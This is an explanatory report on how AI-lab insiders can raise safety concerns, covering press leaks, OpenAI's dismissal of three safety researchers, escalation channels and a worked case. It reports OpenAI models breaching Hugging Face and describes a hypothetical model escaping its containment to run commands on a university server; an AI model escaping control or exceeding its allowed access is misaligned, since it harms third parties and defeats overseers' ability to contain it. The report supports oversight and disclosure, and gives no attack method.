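The collection is broader than its title suggests, and not all of its 16 cases involve a lab employee who reported a danger. In one case, the sources were federal workers and others who knew about the government's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In another, the main source was a former Pentagon contracting official. The case about OpenAI's delayed data centres has little to do with safety.

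The best result came from a leak at Meta. In August 2025 an anonymous employee gave Reuters an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a senator opened an investigation. The leak worked because the document stated the policy in Meta's own words, and readers needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong with it.

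A complaint about testing had less effect. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut testing time from months to days. AIWI says the article led to scrutiny from Congress but lists no change in how long OpenAI tested its models.

AIWI sometimes treats events that followed a story as consequences of it. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the *Washington Post* reported, in February 2026, that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children. But Paris prosecutors had begun investigating X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, a year earlier, so the article is unlikely to have caused the raid, though it might have added evidence.

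Anonymity doesn't always last, and companies have new ways to look for sources. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team reportedly gave it news articles, and it searched for matching internal material and the employees who had access to it. The account relies on a single anonymous source, and it is unclear whether the tool ever identified anyone. Such a search could also bring suspicion on employees who leaked nothing but had access to the material.

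### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. They worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), they had been trying to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

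OpenAI had promised outsiders more access in the summer before the dismissals. Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July breach at Hugging Face. On 12 September, Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. At the end of that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI fired the researchers two days later.

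#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

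More detail came from the press. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Many people use disappearing messages routinely, and using them doesn't show that anyone passed on confidential information, though it might suggest that someone has something to hide. Disappearing messages also leave both sides with less evidence.

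#### The researchers' account

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs. They also deny being the source of an article in *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work on an agreement between companies to limit such designs.

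Their individual explanations differ:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for the investigation while he did it.
- **Balesni** was working on the agreement between companies, which required extensive contact with outsiders. He says that he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
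- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides agree that OpenAI staff were in contact with outside safety groups. They disagree about whether the company had authorised what the researchers did and whether anything they shared was still confidential. Balesni's account is consistent with an honest disagreement, because an employee and a security team could easily differ over which details are sensitive. Wang's explanation does not involve evaluators, so a dispute about outside contacts may not explain all three dismissals. OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle this, and the researchers' letter is a defence of their own conduct.

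Whichever account is right, an insider can't assume that a company will treat an outside evaluator as part of the internal channel, even if the company invited the evaluator in. The employer may treat a conversation that goes beyond what it approved as an external disclosure. Korbak had an official role as METR's contact and still lost his job, by his account over how he carried out that role. OpenAI's policy lets staff contact regulators or Congress, but that freedom doesn't extend to METR or Redwood Research. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

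### Congress asks about the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the firings. They called the three employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and urged OpenAI to maintain a pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight is in place.

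Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had raised a purely internal warning months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and were told in reply that testing had to be quick to keep to the release schedule. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said its new monitoring system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That suggests the two employees were right, and that better monitoring might have given OpenAI time to stop the attack.

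Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to ask about security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither was as open as the lawmakers had asked, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out the two employees' warning, and the lawmakers knew about the warning by October only because it had reached the press.

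The October letter asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions and gave it until 13 November to answer. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline, or whether any of the three researchers will sue. The letter came from members of the minority party, who could not compel an answer. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, when their committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

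## In what order should an insider escalate, and how does sensitive information change the choice?

Both main guides for insiders put the choice of channel late in the process. AIWI suggests checking a concern with independent experts, then speaking to a lawyer, and only then deciding whether to report anything. *The Tech Worker Handbook*, compiled in about 2021 by the whistleblower-support nonprofit The Signals Network, also recommends finding a lawyer early. In it, Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, warns insiders not to make a reporter their first call.

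### How can an insider check a concern without leaking anything?

AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service for insiders who aren't sure whether what they have seen is serious. The insider sends a question with no confidential or identifying details through the Tor network, which hides where a user is connecting from. AIWI helps reword the question, finds independent experts and passes their answers back.

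AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose lab doesn't publish its safety test results. He doesn't want outsiders to know that. He first asks whether his lab should publish them, and AIWI helps him ask instead when labs in general should publish and what leading labs have done. He uses the answers to argue for a change within his team, so he never has to disclose anything.

AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. A question vague enough to prevent that may get a vague answer. Experts can describe what would be worrying, but they can't confirm that it happened. Answers can take several weeks, and AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right or that the insider will stay anonymous.

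Asking colleagues is quicker, and they already know the context. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Colleagues, Unions & Civil Society* suggests neutral questions such as "Does this seem off to you?", but warns that colleagues may tell management.

In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, AIWI warns that conversations with its staff about finding help are "not legally privileged" and could come out in later legal proceedings. It asks people to leave out the details of their concern. The same caution makes sense for Third Opinion, because its experts are not the insider's lawyers. An insider who would have to reveal confidential facts to ask a question should start with a lawyer, who can consult technical experts under privilege.

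### Why see a lawyer before taking any visible step?

Even an internal report can lead to retaliation, so AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* recommends getting legal advice before doing anything else. The company's lawyers can't give that advice, because they represent the company. The company may also ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that stops the insider from speaking. The Signals Network says this can happen after an internal report or once the company suspects that someone may go public.

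AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. As of November 2025, it listed three organisations that offered free, privileged consultations before any disclosure: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. The first consultation can be anonymous. LASST's grants cover only legal costs, while the other two can also help with living expenses and security. AIWI generally recommends approaching one organisation at a time, so that fewer people know about the case.

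Some of the handbook's legal advice is too optimistic. It says non-disclosure agreements don't bind people when the information is "manifestly in the public interest". US courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements on public-policy grounds, but no statute gives AI company staff an exception that broad.

### Should the company hear first?

The main argument for reporting internally first is that the company controls the model and may be able to stop a test or patch a flaw in an afternoon, which no outsider can do. An internal report also keeps dangerous details within a small group and creates a dated record. The Signals Network recommends approaching the team that can fix the problem before trying a hotline, because the offices that run hotlines mostly process and refer cases.

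But a company may be unwilling to fix a problem even when it can. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were told that tests had to move fast. The Signals Network says a record of an internal complaint may help a later case with a regulator but is "by no means necessary". Anyone who complains internally also becomes an obvious suspect if the story later appears in the press.

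The case for reporting internally first is weaker if the company's leaders are implicated, because a report would warn them. If only some of them are, an insider may still be able to reach a board member who wasn't involved, or use the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, which keeps reports from any officer or director they accuse.

Imminent harm, another common reason for skipping the company, is a better reason to tell the company and a regulator on the same day. Internal reviews can take months, but outside bodies are often slower, and the company may be the only party able to stop the harm in time.

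An insider may also fear that a report will lead someone to destroy evidence, and be tempted to copy too much. The handbook quotes the lawyer Mary Inman, who had a client get into trouble for downloading an entire database. She advises taking only relevant documents that the insider can already access as part of the job. Some courts that penalised employees for copying files have suggested that they might have ruled differently if the employee had shown that the files would otherwise be destroyed, but an insider shouldn't rely on that without legal advice.

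An insider has the strongest reason to report outside the company when it has already ignored a report, because they no longer have to guess how it will respond. But silence can also mean that a fix is under way. Someone using SB 53's anonymous process can reasonably escalate after a missed or empty monthly update.

Reporting internally first is a sensible default when the company can fix the problem and the people receiving the report aren't implicated. The Right to Warn letter takes a similar position, asking staff to go to the company first only if it has an adequate process. California law doesn't require an internal report first, though New York's usually does.

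### Which information can go to whom?

An insider should tell each recipient only as much as it needs in order to act, which depends partly on how sensitive the information is.

| Information | Example | Suitable recipients | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and public facts | "The company tests its models too quickly" | Anyone, including the press | A non-disparagement agreement or a defamation claim |
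| Confidential business information | Internal test results or emails | The company, the insider's lawyer or a regulator; Congress after legal advice | Trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and giving the information to the press has no clear protection |
| Technical details that could help someone cause harm | A working method for breaking out of a test environment | The people who will fix it: the company's security staff or an expert government agency | Legislators, reporters and even the insider's lawyer rarely need the method |
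| Classified material | Details of a model's use in a secret military programme | Officials cleared to receive it, through the government's own reporting routes | The insider's lawyer needs clearance too |

A single document can fall into several classes. A test report might contain an engineer's opinion, confidential scores and a working attack. The insider should treat the whole report as dangerous until someone has removed the attack.

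An insider who goes to Congress can limit what they disclose. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises the House of Representatives on working with whistleblowers but cannot accept disclosures. In *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, it recommends starting with a short summary and a timeline, without documents. The insider can instead provide a "roadmap" of documents for Congress to request, which limits the insider's own liability. Leaving out detail also helps protect the insider's identity, since only a few people may have known a particular fact.

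But a roadmap helps only if the recipient can make the company hand over the documents, and a reporter can't. The press is therefore the channel where an insider is most likely to have to supply confidential evidence personally and has the least legal protection.

#### Withholding the method: the cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI limited what they disclosed in December 2026, after unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The National Security Agency then advised a faster move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026).

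The government received the findings, while the public learned that a problem existed and what to do about it. This let organisations start protecting themselves without showing attackers how to exploit the problem. But outsiders can't easily check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. The example is also easier than most insiders' cases, because two large companies were reporting their own discovery, a capable agency was ready to receive it and a remedy already existed.

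#### Classified material

Some AI company staff work on classified government projects, and leaking classified information can be a crime. The lawful routes usually go through an inspector general, a federal agency's internal watchdog, or the congressional intelligence committees. In The Signals Network's handbook, Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project warns that giving classified intelligence to a lawyer without the right clearance is especially risky. AIWI's directory lists three groups with national-security experience: Whistleblower Aid, WHISPeR and Devine's organisation. An insider should ask about clearance before describing the material, and shouldn't decide alone which parts are safe to share.

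### Can the recipient do anything about it?

A regulator needs legal power over the problem, enough expertise to understand it and enough independence to act. The Signals Network suggests checking how often an agency has regulated the company or its industry. It also recommends asking whether the investigator can keep a promise or needs a superior's approval.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has relevant expertise but falls short on the other two. It is part of the Commerce Department and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) found that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

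Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from *The Information*. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. An insider's report about a politically favoured company might therefore reach people with reasons to play it down.

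Legislators can hold hearings, draw press attention and push a regulator to act, but an individual member or committee can't order a company to fix a model. Congressional offices are also overworked and don't have to help whistleblowers. They are often more useful alongside a regulator than instead of one. According to The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), an insider can go to both at once, and Congress can press the agency to keep the case moving.

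A journalist can reach the public, and in several earlier cases companies changed course within days or weeks of a story. The insider has some control before publication but very little afterwards. The Signals Network's handbook advises agreeing in advance with the reporter on what they may publish and how the story will describe the source. It also recommends asking when the reporter will seek comment from the company, because that contact will alert it.

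### A worked case: a model escapes and nobody reports it

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in California, who doesn't work on catastrophic risk, is reading old test logs. She finds that three weeks earlier a model exploited a flaw in the software meant to contain it, reached the internet and ran commands on a university's server for two hours. Her manager says the team has "dealt with it". As far as she can tell, the company hasn't told anyone outside the team, including its board, the university and the state.

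The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its models' breach of Hugging Face and later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that AI companies still decide for themselves which failures matter and what to tell the public about them. If this engineer stays silent, the university may never find out.

She probably isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53, so her lawyer would look for a suspected violation of law. The best place to start is the company's published safety framework. If it promises to tell the board about escapes, failing to do so may have broken state law, and section 1102.5 would protect her report. The company may not have had to tell the state, because an escape that injured nobody might not count as a critical safety incident. AIWI also mentions computer-crime laws, but it's unclear how they apply when no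 human told the model to break in.

| Recipient | What it needs | What she should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Board | What the model reached, who knew, whether the flaw is still open and what she wants done | The working attack, which should go to the security team |
| Regulator | Dates, the rule the company may have broken and where it keeps the logs | The working attack, unless the agency can use it and receive it securely |
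| Congressional committee | A one-page timeline, the danger to the public and a list of documents to request | The documents themselves and all technical details of the flaw |
| Reporter | That an escape happened, that the company told no one and a way to confirm both | The attack and the name of the flawed software; any internal document until her lawyer has advised on it |

If the company has fixed the flaw, she has time to see a lawyer first. She then sends a signed report to the head of safety and the board. An anonymous report would offer little protection, because her manager already knows she has seen the logs. She asks the company to warn the university within three days, because the university's server may still be compromised, and to explain its own silence within two weeks.

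If the company refuses or doesn't answer, her lawyer takes the suspected violation to the California Attorney General. If the Attorney General lacks the power to act or does nothing, she approaches a congressional committee. She goes to the press last, because a convincing story would probably need confidential evidence, and no statute would clearly protect her for providing it.

If the flaw is still exploitable, she should report it separately from her complaint about the company's secrecy. That day, she should send the security team full details in an ordinary bug report that accuses no one, and call a lawyer. The complaint can wait until she has had legal advice.

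If the company hasn't closed the flaw or stopped the tests by the next day, her lawyer contacts the Attorney General and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that helps coordinate fixes for software flaws. CISA matters most if other companies use the same software. The lawyer should check the client's legal position before sharing the details, because trade-secret immunity won't cover a bug report that alleges no violation of law.

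She shouldn't go to a committee or a reporter while a fix is under way, since news of the escape could prompt attackers to look for the flaw. But if neither the company nor the government acts, a public warning may be the only way to reach other users of the software. The warning should tell them what to switch off without explaining how the attack works.
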